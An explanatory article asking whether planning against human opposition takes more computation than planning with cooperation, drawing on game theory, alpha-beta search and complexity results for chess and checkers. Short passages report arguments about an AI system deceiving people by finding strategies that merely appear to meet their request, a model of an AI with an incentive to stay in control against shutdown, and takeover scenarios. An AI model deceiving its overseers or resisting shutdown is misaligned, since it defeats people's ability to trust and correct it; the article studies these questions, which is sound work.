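# Is planning against human opponents computationally harder than planning with human cooperation?

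## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

In computer science and decision theory, planning means searching for actions that lead from the current state to a goal. How much computation the search takes depends on how the environment responds, and other people complicate it because they have their own goals and can also plan ahead. Computer scientists have compared planning with and without an adversary since the 1970s, mostly through board games and logic puzzles. Some writers on AI safety have drawn a hopeful conclusion from this comparison.

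The claim is that a harmful plan should take more computation to find than a benign plan for the same goal, because people resist plans that harm them. A planner who faces resistance needs a response to whatever the other side does next, not just one sequence of steps that works, so the planning problem becomes a game. Games, on this argument, take more computation to solve than the same problems without an adversary. Finding a harmful plan would therefore use more of an AI system's limited computing power.

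### A factory, with the town and against it

Suppose a firm wants to build a factory at the edge of a town, and the town consents. The firm needs a list of perhaps ten steps, such as buying the land, obtaining the permit, connecting the power and pouring the foundations. The list may be hard to draw up, because the steps depend on each other and the only affordable crane is available only in May. But once the list exists, the planning is over, and the town does its part by issuing the permit and keeping the road clear.

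Now suppose the residents want to stop the factory. After each step they can file an objection, sue, or block the road. With three possible replies to each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible courses of events, and the firm has to know its next move in 29,524 situations. These counts show how long a full set of instructions could get. They do not by themselves measure how hard it is to find a good set, because one rule, such as "if they sue, settle", can cover many situations.

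The *planner* is the agent, human or machine, that searches for a way to reach a goal. In this example, it is the firm. The town is an *opponent* if it chooses its actions to stop the planner from reaching the goal, and a *helper* if it chooses them to bring the goal about. Weather and soil form a *chance environment*, which responds at random. A *plan* is a single sequence of actions leading to the goal, like the ten-step list. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation that may arise, including every reply an opponent might make.

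A planner without opponents may still need a strategy, because it may have to react to chance events such as rain. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and machine learning, counts the strategies open to a single agent that has two possible actions and receives one of two possible observations at each of ten steps. The count has more than 105,000 digits, while the number of plans of the same length is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The calculation includes no opponent, so the jump from plans to strategies comes from having to react, whatever the planner is reacting to. Isolating the effect of hostility requires holding the rest of the task fixed. The *cost of opposition* is therefore the extra computation needed when people resist, compared with the same task when they help.

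That computation goes into two kinds of work. *Search* is examining possible courses of action, as when the firm's lawyers work through what to do after each possible lawsuit. *Modelling* is predicting what others will do, as when the firm studies the residents to learn who would sue. Doing more of one can reduce the need for the other. If the firm knew exactly how the town would respond to every step, it could go back to a ten-step plan, but it would need a lot of modelling to learn this.

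### Zero-sum games and the minimax strategy

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains, the other loses. In one small part of the factory dispute, two roads lead to the site, and each day one of them is out of use. The firm must choose a road for its lorries before it learns which one is out of use. The numbers are the loads that arrive.

| | North road out of use | South road out of use |
|---|---|---|
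| Firm uses the north road | 2 | 8 |
| Firm uses the south road | 6 | 4 |

If the town is an opponent, it decides each day which road to block, also without knowing the firm's choice, and counts every load that arrives as a loss. A firm that always uses the north road can rely on only 2 loads, since the residents will notice and block it. Always using the south road guarantees 4. The firm does better if it chooses at random each day, taking the north road with probability ¼. If the town blocks the north road, the firm averages ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 6 = 5 loads, and if the town blocks the south road, it averages ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4 = 5. No other rule guarantees a higher average, because the town can hold the firm to 5 by tossing a fair coin to decide which road to block. This random choice is the firm's *minimax strategy*, the strategy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent.

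The result changes if the firm faces a helper or random storms instead of an opponent. A helper would schedule its repairs on the south road, and the firm would use the north road and receive 8 loads every day. If storms close the north road one day in four, and the south road is out of use on the other three, the north road yields an average of 6.5 loads a day and the south road 4.5, so the firm uses the north road every day.

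An opponent may also have predictable habits. Suppose the firm knows that the town blocks the north road nine days in ten. The firm's *best response*, the strategy that does best against a particular, known strategy of the others, is to use the south road every day, for an average of 5.8 loads. That beats the minimax guarantee, but if the residents catch on and block the south road instead, the firm drops to 4. According to Garrido-Merchán, a planner may treat other agents as part of its environment, and solve an ordinary one-agent planning problem, only as long as their behaviour stays fixed rather than adapting.

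In this example, opposition cuts the firm's deliveries from 8 to 5 but barely changes the amount of computation. The firm picks the largest of four numbers when it has a helper and solves one linear equation when it faces an opponent. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves any two-player zero-sum game in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. So an opponent alone does not make a problem intractable. The difficulty arises when a game is too big to write out as a table. A table for the whole factory dispute would need a row for each of the firm's complete strategies, and there are far too many to list.

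### How computer scientists measure difficulty

*Worst-case complexity* describes how the computation needed to solve the hardest instances of a problem grows with the size of the instance. A problem is a family of questions, such as whether a map contains a route between two towns shorter than a given length. Each combination of map, towns and length is an instance, and its size is the length of its description. A single chess position on the ordinary board has no worst-case complexity because its size is fixed, so theorists study chess on n × n boards. Most instances that people meet in practice may be much easier than the hardest ones.

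The most important distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. Suppose a machine performs a billion steps a second, and one method needs n³ steps while another needs 2ⁿ. At n = 50, the first finishes in about a tenth of a millisecond and the second in 13 days. At n = 100, the first takes a millisecond and the second about 40 trillion years. Double exponential growth, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, is faster still and reaches a 309-digit number at n = 10.

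Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources that suffice for the hardest instances. Six classes matter for games and planning.

| Class | Resources that suffice | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Does this map contain a route shorter than a given length? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Does this social network contain 300 people who are all friends with each other? |
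| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. Can the player who wants the formula true always succeed? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time | Can White force a win from this position on an n × n chessboard? |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long | Can several helpers, each seeing only part of the situation, reach a given result within a limited number of steps? |
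| 2-EXPTIME | Double exponential time | In a game described by its rules, can a player who sees only part of the position force a win? |

The example for NP comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Given 300 names, a computer can quickly check that every pair are friends, but there are far too many possible groups to find such a group by trying them all. NEXP is defined the same way, except that the check may take exponential time. Its example in the table is *decentralised cooperation*, in which agents share one goal but each sees only part of the situation and must act on what it sees.

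A problem is *complete* for a class when it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class, and an efficient method for one would yield an efficient method for every problem in the class. The friendship problem is complete for NP, and Computational Complexity estimates that tens of thousands of others are too, including the colouring of maps with three colours. Chess on n × n boards is complete for EXPTIME. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) showed that the version in which both sides cooperate towards checkmate is complete for PSPACE.

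A problem can move up the list of complexity classes even without an opponent. Garrido-Merchán reports that, for a single planner in an environment that involves chance and is written out state by state, finding the best course of action is complete for P if the planner always sees the full state, but complete for PSPACE if it sees only part of the state and acts for a limited number of steps.

### Which gaps are proved

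Each class in the table contains all those above it, but a class might turn out to hold exactly the same problems as a smaller one. Some classes have been proven to differ. The time hierarchy theorem shows that sufficiently more time always solves more problems, which implies that P differs from EXPTIME. A matching theorem for memory shows that exponential memory solves problems that polynomial memory cannot. Double exponential time is enough to solve any problem that exponential memory can, so PSPACE differs from 2-EXPTIME.

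Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, that NP differs from PSPACE, or that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME. P is known to differ from EXPTIME, so at least one of these three pairs must differ. Most theorists expect that all three do.

Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in early December 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had been 97% confident that they do. That autumn, he lowered his confidence to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain NP-complete problems about logical formulas require exponential time. In November, after both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, Aaronson (2026) went back up to 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". In early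 December, Fortnow advised readers of Computational Complexity not to hold their breath for AI to settle the question.

For the claim about harmful plans, this means that if a task is in P with a helper and EXPTIME-complete with an opponent, the opponent provably makes the task harder in the worst case. If the same change takes a task from PSPACE-complete to EXPTIME-complete, as in chess, the added difficulty rests on a widely held conjecture. The refutation of the hypothesis also shows that a problem can be NP-complete without needing fully exponential time.

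### Three questions that are easy to run together

Complexity theory addresses whether opposition makes plans harder to find, which is a separate question from whether opposition makes fewer plans succeed. If the town council holds an absolute veto and means to use it, no plan for the factory will work, but the firm can find that out in an afternoon. A chess endgame may take weeks of computing to solve, even though a player who finds the winning line is certain to win. An observer who sees harmful schemes fail more often than benign ones therefore learns little about how much computation went into them.

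Whether harmful plans are the ones that meet opposition is an empirical question about people. A town may support a factory for years because nobody knows it is poisoning the groundwater, and a competitor may campaign against a clean one. Resistance depends on what people notice, what they want and what they can do about it, all of which are only loosely related to harm. Models of conflict between people and machines often take resistance as given. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), for instance, analyses an AI agent that humans might shut down. It starts from the result that, for almost all possible reward functions, an optimal agent has an incentive to stay in control. Such a model can describe how an agent would act once people are in a position to stop it, but not how often a harmful plan would bring people to that point.

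Defenders of the claim say that opposition makes planning harder because the planner must find an answer to every reply. Some critics respond that planning with cooperation can take just as much computation, especially when the helpers cannot see what the others see. Other critics accept that opposition makes planning harder between equals, but argue that a planner far more capable than people avoids this difficulty by predicting them or by acting in ways they cannot counter. Defenders answer that greater capability reduces the difficulty but does not remove it.

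## The case that opposition makes planning harder

The claim has no standard statement. People make it mostly in blog posts and comment threads about AI safety, often in a sentence or two while making another point, and they disagree about what the extra work is.

Some versions of the argument concern deception. Suppose people ask an AI system for a strategy that produces one result, but the system is pursuing a different one. It has to find a strategy that achieves its own goal and also appears to achieve theirs. One commenter concluded that a system with just enough ability to do what people asked could not carry out the deception. Suppose that one candidate strategy in 1,000 works. A planner that tries candidates at random needs about 1,000 tries. If only one working strategy in 100 also passes for something else, a deceptive planner needs about 100,000. An honest planner mostly avoids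 this extra requirement, because a strategy that really produces the requested result tends to look like it does. Another participant agreed that the deceptive task is harder than the honest one, but pointed out that a strategy that convinces people and achieves nothing is easier to find than a working strategy of either kind. Neither participant knew how much more ability the deceptive task requires.

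Others argue that opposition makes planning harder because plans have to be more robust. When nobody is working against a plan, it can have gaps, and the search can stop at the first plan that works. Adversaries look for gaps, so the search has to find a plan that leaves none, which rules out most of the options. One commenter gave the example of a self-driving lorry that stops for pedestrians, which delivers food perfectly well until thieves learn to stand in front of it. The commenter did not find this added difficulty reassuring. Armies, police forces, political campaigns and competing companies already have adversaries, so they have reason to use the more thorough kind of search, which the commenter thought would make AI dangerous.

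Sceptics of AI takeover argue that an AI system plotting against its makers uses computing power on the plot that a system with no such aim could use for its work. They also doubt that any computer could calculate every step of a plan to defeat humanity. If none could, the planner would have to experiment, which takes time and may attract attention.

Computers on a network use security protocols to identify users and authenticate transactions. Such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known ones years after publication. For example, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published an authentication protocol with three essential messages in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a flaw in it in 1995. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham attribute the difficulty to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will, so that the designer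 is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

The protocol designer, though, is the one protecting people. The designer has to commit to a protocol that withstands every attack, while the attacker can study the finished protocol and needs only one attack that works. Whoever has to commit first must plan for every reply. The claim about harmful plans therefore holds only if the harmful planner has to commit first and its victims can still respond after it acts.

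### One line of moves against 24.3 million

The strongest version of the argument is about the logical form of the two problems. Let m₁, m₂, … be the planner's moves and r₁, r₂, … the replies. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

- With a helper, the planner can succeed if ∃m₁ ∃r₁ ∃m₂ ∃r₂ … such that the planner reaches the goal.
- With an opponent, the planner can succeed if ∃m₁ ∀r₁ ∃m₂ ∀r₂ … such that the planner reaches the goal.

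Computer scientists call the second pattern *alternation*. The mathematics paper *A min-max random game on a graph that is not a tree* (Cardona-Tobón, Sturm and Swart, 2024) accordingly defines a winning strategy as one that wins against every strategy the other player could use.

Suppose a task takes ten turns, the planner moves first, the two sides alternate, and each has 30 possible moves at every turn. There are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible lines of play. With a helper, the planner needs a plan, which is a single line that succeeds. With an opponent, the planner needs a strategy, which specifies a first move, an answer to each of the 30 possible replies, an answer to each of the 30 replies that could follow each answer, and so on. The complete strategy specifies a move in 837,931 situations and has to succeed in all 30⁵, or 24.3 million, lines that the opponent's choices could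 produce. A computer that checks a million lines a second would confirm the plan in a microsecond and the strategy in 24 seconds. If the task took 20 turns, the plan would still be a single line, now of 20 moves, but the strategy would cover 590 trillion lines, which would take the same computer almost 19 years to check.

A planner can avoid writing the strategy down by choosing one move, waiting for the reply and then planning again. This saves memory but very little computation if the planner needs to be certain of success, because it has to check 24.3 million lines before the first move. After the first reply, 810,000 lines remain, and after the second, 27,000, so replanning adds only about 3% to the total.

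The number of replies open to the opponent matters much more than the number of moves open to the planner. If the opponent had only three useful replies at each turn, the strategy would cover 3⁵ = 243 lines, however many moves the planner could choose from. Chess players exploit this when they attack with a series of checks, since a player in check usually has few legal moves. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994), a study of how efficiently game programs search, notes that a forced series of checks may let a program settle a position with a smaller search. A planner facing human opponents might likewise prefer steps that leave them few replies.

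### How a search skips most of the tree

Finding a winning strategy rarely requires examining all 590 trillion courses. Game programs use a method called *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips any branch that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the firm that wants to build a factory chooses one of three sites, and the hostile town then chooses one of three responses. The numbers are the firm's profits.

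| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Site B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Site C | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The firm reads the first row and sees that the town would choose response 1, so site A guarantees a profit of 5. It then reads the 3 in the second row and skips the other two numbers, because the town could hold it to 3 at site B, which already makes that site worse than site A. The firm rules out site C in the same way after reading the 4. Thanks to a lucky order, it has read only five of the nine numbers. If it had taken the sites in the order B, C, A and read each row from the highest number to the lowest, it would have had to read all nine.

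With b moves at each turn and d turns, alpha-beta must examine at least

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final outcomes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. For the three sites, that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For 30 moves and ten turns, it is 48,599,999. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, credits the bound to James Slagle and John Dixon in 1969. Plaat and colleagues take it from a 1975 paper by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, which *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, part of a text on parallel computing, calls the standard source on the mathematics of the method.

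The bound has two large terms because an exact result needs two proofs. To establish that its best guaranteed profit is 5, the firm must show that it has a strategy that never yields less and that the town has a strategy that never allows more. In the ten-turn task, each proof covers 30⁵ outcomes. The proofs share only the outcome that results when both sides play their best, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting it twice. Determining only whether a planner can win takes just one of the two proofs, which brings the figure back to 24.3 million.

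The better a program chooses which move to try first, the closer its search comes to the minimum. Plaat and colleagues measured this in three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. The first move tried was good enough more than 90 to 95% of the time at positions that the programs had already searched deeply and where a single good move could end the search. The programs did somewhat worse near the end of the search. The best chess programs of the period reportedly examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. Programs can go below the formula's figure by recognising positions they have already reached by another order of moves. Doing so shrank the minimal tree by a factor of four in chess at a depth of nine turns and by a factor of nine in checkers at fifteen.

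Without good guesses, the search is much larger. Pearl calculated its average growth for trees whose outcomes have random scores. With 30 moves at each turn, his formula implies that every additional turn multiplies the search by about 11.4, compared with 5.5 under perfect ordering and 30 when the search skips nothing. Over ten turns, that is about 40 billion outcomes. Expertise can therefore save a lot of computation, but where every line of play leads to a different outcome, even a perfect expert would have to check 24.3 million outcomes over those ten turns to confirm a guaranteed win.

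### When a helper does not shorten the search

An exhaustive search takes the same amount of computation whether the other side helps or resists, because the tree has 590 trillion outcomes either way. Opposition affects the amount of computation only by changing how early the search can stop. The minimum number of outcomes the search must examine before stopping depends on what the planner is trying to establish.

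| What the planner wants to establish | With a helper | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| That it can succeed | 1 | 24.3 million |
| That it cannot succeed | 590 trillion | 24.3 million |
| The best score it can be sure of | 590 trillion | 48.6 million |

The argument about harmful plans relies on the top row. In the other two rows, planning with a helper is the larger task. To show that no plan works, a planner with a helper has to rule out every course of events, because the last one it checks might succeed. A planner facing an opponent only has to find one damaging reply to each thing it might do. Finding the best score also takes more work with a helper. The firm could skip the 8 and the 9 in the row for site B only because a hostile town would never choose them. A helpful town would choose the 9, so the firm would have to read the whole table, unless it already knew that no profit could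 exceed 9.

How much a helper saves also depends on how common successful courses are. Suppose they are scattered at random. If one course in 1,000 succeeds, a planner with a helper finds one after about 1,000 tries. If one in a billion succeeds, it needs about a billion tries. A planner with an opponent is almost certain to lose in that second case, but it can find this out by examining only about 24.3 million outcomes, because nearly every reply it looks at defeats it. That is about one-fortieth of the search the planner with a helper needs.

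Defenders of the claim can fairly object that successful courses of action are not scattered at random in ordinary life. Firms have built factories before, so a planner with the town's consent can start from what worked elsewhere and fix one difficulty at a time. The top row is the right comparison for tasks like these, but less clearly so for cooperative tasks that nobody yet knows how to do, such as curing a disease, where the planner may search for years even with everyone's help.

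### Fewer ways to succeed

Opposition also reduces the number of ways to succeed, and a model with random outcomes separates this effect from the amount of computation required. Cardona-Tobón and colleagues describe a game that Pearl analysed in 1980, in which two players take turns choosing between two moves and a biased coin decides in advance who wins each possible outcome. The planner moves first, the opponent moves last, and each outcome is a success for the planner with probability s.

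One can work backwards from the end, as *A limit theorem for selectors* (2014) does for the same kind of game. Just before the opponent's last move, the planner is safe only if both remaining outcomes are successes, which has probability s². One move earlier, the planner chooses between two such positions and needs at least one to be safe, which has probability 1 − (1 − s²)². Substituting this value for s in the same formula gives the probability for a game with one more round, and so on.

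| Share of outcomes that are successes | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 35% | 23% | 10% | 2% |
| 70% | 74% | 80% | 86% | 94% | 98% |

The table shows the planner's chance of having a winning strategy. As the game gets longer, this chance approaches 100% if the share of successes is above about 61.8%, and zero if it is below. With a helper, the planner would fail only if none of the outcomes were a success. In the five-round game with a share of 50%, all 1,024 outcomes would have to be failures, which has a probability of 1 in 2^1,024.

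Giving both sides more moves to choose from makes it harder for the planner to win. With n moves at each turn, the planner is unlikely to have a winning strategy in a long game if the share of successful outcomes is below the number x that satisfies xⁿ + x = 1. The same equation appears in Pearl's formula for the average number of positions that alpha-beta search examines. For 30 moves, x is about 92%. If 90% of outcomes are successes, the planner has a winning strategy 73% of the time in a one-round game, 0.2% of the time in a two-round game and practically never in a five-round game, where a competent opponent can almost always force a failure.

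These percentages measure lost opportunity and would be the same for a planner with unlimited computing power. As for computation, Pearl reports that for almost all random trees with a limited set of possible scores, such as win and loss, the average search grows at the same rate as a perfectly ordered one. The exception is a tree whose share of successes lies exactly on the dividing line, where the search grows faster. So in this model, search takes the most computation when the outcome is in doubt, and a planner whom opposition has left with no chance can find that out with relatively little.

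In the model, one move can turn near-certain success into failure. In a real dispute, a firm with good lawyers and a sound permit is likely to stay in a strong position whatever its opponent does next. Opposition therefore probably destroys a planner's chances more quickly in the model than in real disputes.

Cardona-Tobón and colleagues also study a version in which the opponent has less influence. The outcome still depends on the order of the planner's moves, but only on how many times the opponent plays each of its two moves. In a five-round game, each of the planner's 32 possible sequences of moves can now end in six ways instead of 32. If 70% of outcomes are successes, there is a 98% chance that at least one sequence succeeds against everything the opponent can do, compared with about 1 in 2,800 in the original game. A planner with such a sequence can fix all its moves in advance, so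 it doesn't need a strategy for responding to the opponent. In long games of this kind, such a sequence almost certainly exists if more than 50% of outcomes are successes. If the planner can react to the opponent's moves, the threshold is lower, at about 29% in simulations.

A town with 30 ways to object may be this kind of opponent. If every objection has the same effect, a month's delay, only the number of objections matters. The firm can put six spare months in the schedule without working out who will object to what. The 24.3 million lines are therefore an upper estimate of what a strategy has to deal with, and the true figure depends on how many of the replies require different answers.

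### Anticipating an opponent who anticipates

So far, the planner has prepared for every reply. If it instead tries to predict which reply will come, it faces a different difficulty, because an opponent changes its behaviour once someone has understood it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised this difficulty in a 1950 passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*. He wrote that the scientist plays a game against disorganisation, and asked whether this enemy was Manichaean, a force actively opposed to order, or Augustinian, the mere absence of order. A chance environment is Augustinian. It may take years to understand, but it does not change in response to being understood.

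The military strategist Edward Luttwak made this the basis of his theory of war in *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987). An army choosing between a good road and a bad one may do better on the bad road because the enemy will not expect anyone to use it. Without an enemy, the army would have no reason to consider the bad road. But if an army always reasons this way, the enemy can predict its choice and wait for it on the bad road.

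The firm's choice between the north and south roads shows how the reasoning becomes circular. A firm that ignores the town takes the north road, hoping for 8 loads a day. A town that expects this blocks the north road. A firm that expects the block takes the south road and gets 6 loads. A town that expects that blocks the south road, and the firm gets 4. A firm that expects this second block returns to the north road. Each further step of anticipation changes the firm's choice again, so the reasoning never settles on one road.

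When the two sides take turns and can see everything that has happened, as in chess, the circle does not arise. The player who moves last picks the best remaining outcome, the player before them can work out what that will be, and so on back to the first move. The circle does arise when the sides choose at the same time or hide their choices, even if neither wants a fight. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks he is.

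Economists often describe behavior in such situations with *level-k models*, which cut the regress off after a few steps. A level-0 player follows some simple habit, such as taking the better road. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. Players who anticipated one another without limit would all choose zero. Someone who expects random choices, averaging 50, should choose about 33, and someone who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose about 22. Many players' first choices were near 33 or 22, which suggests that they had reasoned one or two steps ahead.

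A planner that knows its opponent's level of reasoning can predict every reply, so it again only has to find a single line of ten moves. Each additional level adds one more problem of this kind, so the computation needed to model the opponent grows linearly with the number of levels, not exponentially. But if the planner misjudges the level, an opponent that has thought one step further will anticipate its plan and counter it.

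The minimax strategy avoids the regress. A firm that chooses its road at random in the right proportions averages 5 loads whatever the town does, so it does not need to know what the town expects. But it also cannot take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, or get the 8 loads that a friendly town would allow.

In a large game, this caution also requires more computation. To guarantee a result, a planner has to prepare for all 24.3 million lines of reply, including those no real opponent would think of, while a planner that relies on predictions can leave most of them out. How far predictions about real people can be trusted is a separate dispute. If the town is helping and can communicate, the firm needs neither a guarantee nor predictions, because it can tell the town which road it will use. Telling residents who oppose the firm would be pointless, because they would either disbelieve it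 or block that road.

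## The same problem with a helper and with an opponent

A strategy against an opponent may have to cover millions of lines of play, but a clever method might find it without checking them all. For some problems, complexity theorists can prove that no method is fast on the hardest instances. They have also classified several problems in two versions, one where the other side helps and one where it resists. Comparing the two comes close to a controlled measurement of how much harder opposition makes planning. In all of these problems, both sides see everything and nothing happens by chance.

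The simplest example is a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula that the planner wants to make true. Goldberg (2022) calls the players ∃ and ∀ in *Computational Complexity*, a set of Oxford lecture slides. Suppose the formula is true when x and y differ, and the planner sets x before the other player sets y. A helper makes the formula true by choosing the opposite value, while an opponent makes it false by copying the planner's value. If the opponent has to go first, the planner can always succeed. For formulas of any length, deciding whether the planner can succeed is NP-complete with a helper and PSPACE-complete with an opponent.

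### How much an opponent adds in general

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer worked out what an opponent adds across whole classes of problems. They imagined a computer whose work can branch in two ways. An existential branch (∃) succeeds if at least one continuation succeeds, and a universal branch (∀) succeeds only if every continuation does. A problem with a helper needs only existential branches, while an opponent's replies need universal ones. They proved that machines with both kinds of branch can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE using polynomial time, and exactly those in EXPTIME using polynomial space.

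Alternating polynomial time corresponds to games that end within polynomially many moves. An ordinary computer can solve such a game by checking the lines of play one at a time. This takes a lot of time but little memory, because the computer only has to store the current line and which branches it has tried. For the ten-turn task, which has 590 trillion lines, the computer stores about ten moves at a time.

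Conversely, any computation that uses polynomial memory can become a short game. Suppose one player claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes". The player writes down what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The opponent picks the half it doubts, the first player writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left, and anyone can check it. If the original claim was false, at least one half always contains an error, and the opponent can keep choosing that half. A computation of 2ⁿ steps takes n rounds, so deciding who wins a short game can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

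Alternating polynomial space corresponds to games whose positions are easy to write down but which may go on for a very long time. If every position and move has already been listed, a computer can solve such a game by marking the positions where the planner has reached the goal and working backwards. On the planner's turn, it marks a position as soon as one move leads to a marked position, but on the opponent's turn, every move must lead to one. With a helper, one such move is enough on either side's turn. In both cases the computer needs to look at each move only once, so a million positions with 30 moves each take about 30 million steps.

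Even so, the problem is complete for P with an opponent and for NL with a helper. NL is the class of problems that a computer can solve by guessing and keeping only a few places on the list in memory at once. It is part of P, and nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they do, the two versions differ in memory use and in how well many processors can share the work, since both can be solved in polynomial time.

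Chess is defined by a set of rules, which allow an enormous number of positions. Each of the 64 squares on a standard board is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are up to 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. On an n × n board, the limit is 13 to the power n². Marking them all takes exponential time, so games of this kind are in EXPTIME.

With a helper, a computer can save memory by using a method that Walter Savitch published in 1970. To find out whether the two sides can reach a target within 1,024 moves, the computer tries every halfway position and checks whether they can get there in 512 moves and reach the target in another 512. It checks each half in the same way, and because it can reuse memory, it never needs to store more than about ten halfway positions at once. This is very slow, but it keeps the problem in PSPACE. The method fails against an opponent because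 the position after 512 moves depends on the opponent's replies, so there is no single halfway position to check.

Chandra and colleagues also showed that such games can be as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. One player claims that a certain memory cell held a certain symbol at a certain step of a long computation, and supports this with claims about four cells one step earlier, which together determine the symbol. The opponent disputes one of the four, and the players repeat this until they reach the start of the computation, where anyone can check the claim. Each position consists of little more than a cell, a step and a symbol, so it stays small even if the computation takes exponentially long.

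An opponent has this effect only if it gets to respond many times. Chandra and colleagues include a theorem by Allan Borodin about games in which play switches between the sides only polynomially many times. If positions have polynomial size, these games can be solved with polynomial memory, even if each side makes exponentially many moves before the other responds.

### Chess with a willing and an unwilling opponent

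In a *helpmate*, White and Black cooperate to get the black king checkmated. Brunner and colleagues prove in one line that deciding whether a position allows a helpmate is in PSPACE. A position on an n × n board fits in polynomial memory, so a computer that is allowed to guess can find the moves one at a time while storing only the current position. Savitch's theorem shows that polynomial memory is still enough without guessing. The full list of moves may be too long to check quickly, because some pairs of legal positions are exponentially many moves apart.

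Even in ordinary tournaments, an arbiter may have to solve a helpmate to rule correctly when a player runs out of time. That player loses only if some series of legal moves could still end in their being checkmated.

Brunner and colleagues proved that helpmates can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE by building chess positions that imitate Subway Shuffle, a one-player puzzle about moving coloured tokens along a network. Lines of white bishops serve as the connections, and walls of stuck pawns and bishops keep the pieces in place. White makes all the useful moves, while Black moves a trapped bishop back and forth because the rules require Black to move. Black's cooperation therefore doesn't make the problem any easier than the one-player puzzle.

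If Black resists, White needs a forced mate. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White has one is EXPTIME-complete. A limit on the number of moves makes the problem easier. James Storer showed in 1983 that it is PSPACE-complete if White must mate within polynomially many moves. For any fixed number of moves, such as three, it takes only polynomial time. Deciding whether there is a helpmate within polynomially many moves is in NP, because the list of moves is short enough to check in polynomial time.

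A forced mate and a helpmate have the same goal, but in a forced mate Black is also trying to win, so the extra difficulty may come from Black's own threats or from how hard checkmate is to achieve. A useful comparison is the *selfmate*, in which White has to force Black to checkmate White and Black tries to avoid it. If Black cooperated, the problem would be a helpmate with the colours swapped, which is PSPACE-complete. Zhang (2022) proved in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* that the selfmate problem, where Black resists, is EXPTIME-complete.

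Zhang illustrates selfmates with a 1912 problem by Wolfgang Pauly, in which White must force Black to give mate within two moves. The only solution starts by promoting a pawn to a knight. Promoting it to a queen fails because the queen could block the intended mating check, and the rules would require White to do so. After the knight promotion, Black has three possible replies. One gives mate at once, and White has a different answer to each of the other two that forces Black to give mate. If Black were cooperating, White would need to find only one of these three lines.

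The proof for large boards reuses the one for forced mate. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein had built chess positions that imitate a game about two logical formulas, one for each player. On each turn, a player changes the value of one of their own variables, and loses if the change makes their own formula true. Rooks represent the variables. If Black loses the formula game, a white queen can break out, travel to another part of the board and give mate. Zhang changed only the queen's destination. When the queen arrives there, Black has only one legal move, which checkmates White.

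The long struggle over the variables and the complexity class both stay the same. Black's resistance therefore explains the difference between selfmate and helpmate better than the goal does, since both can end in the same checkmate. As with forced mate, though, the difference from helpmate depends on the conjecture that PSPACE and EXPTIME are not equal.

### Checkers, where the difference can disappear

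Bosboom, Congero and colleagues (2018), in *Losing at Checkers is Hard*, study a version of checkers in which every move must capture a piece, so a game cannot have more moves than there are pieces on the board. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether two cooperating players can remove all the pieces of one colour is NP-complete. The goals differ slightly, since the cooperating players may remove either colour, while a player with an opponent wins by leaving the other side unable to capture.

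Ordinary checkers lets pieces move without capturing, so games can last much longer. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers against an opponent is EXPTIME-complete. Brunner and colleagues mention in passing that cooperative checkers is NP-complete, but Bosboom and colleagues proved this only for the version in which every move captures and for a version that ends after two moves. In 2018 they listed the unrestricted cooperative game as an open problem, though it is no harder than PSPACE, for the same reason as helpmate.

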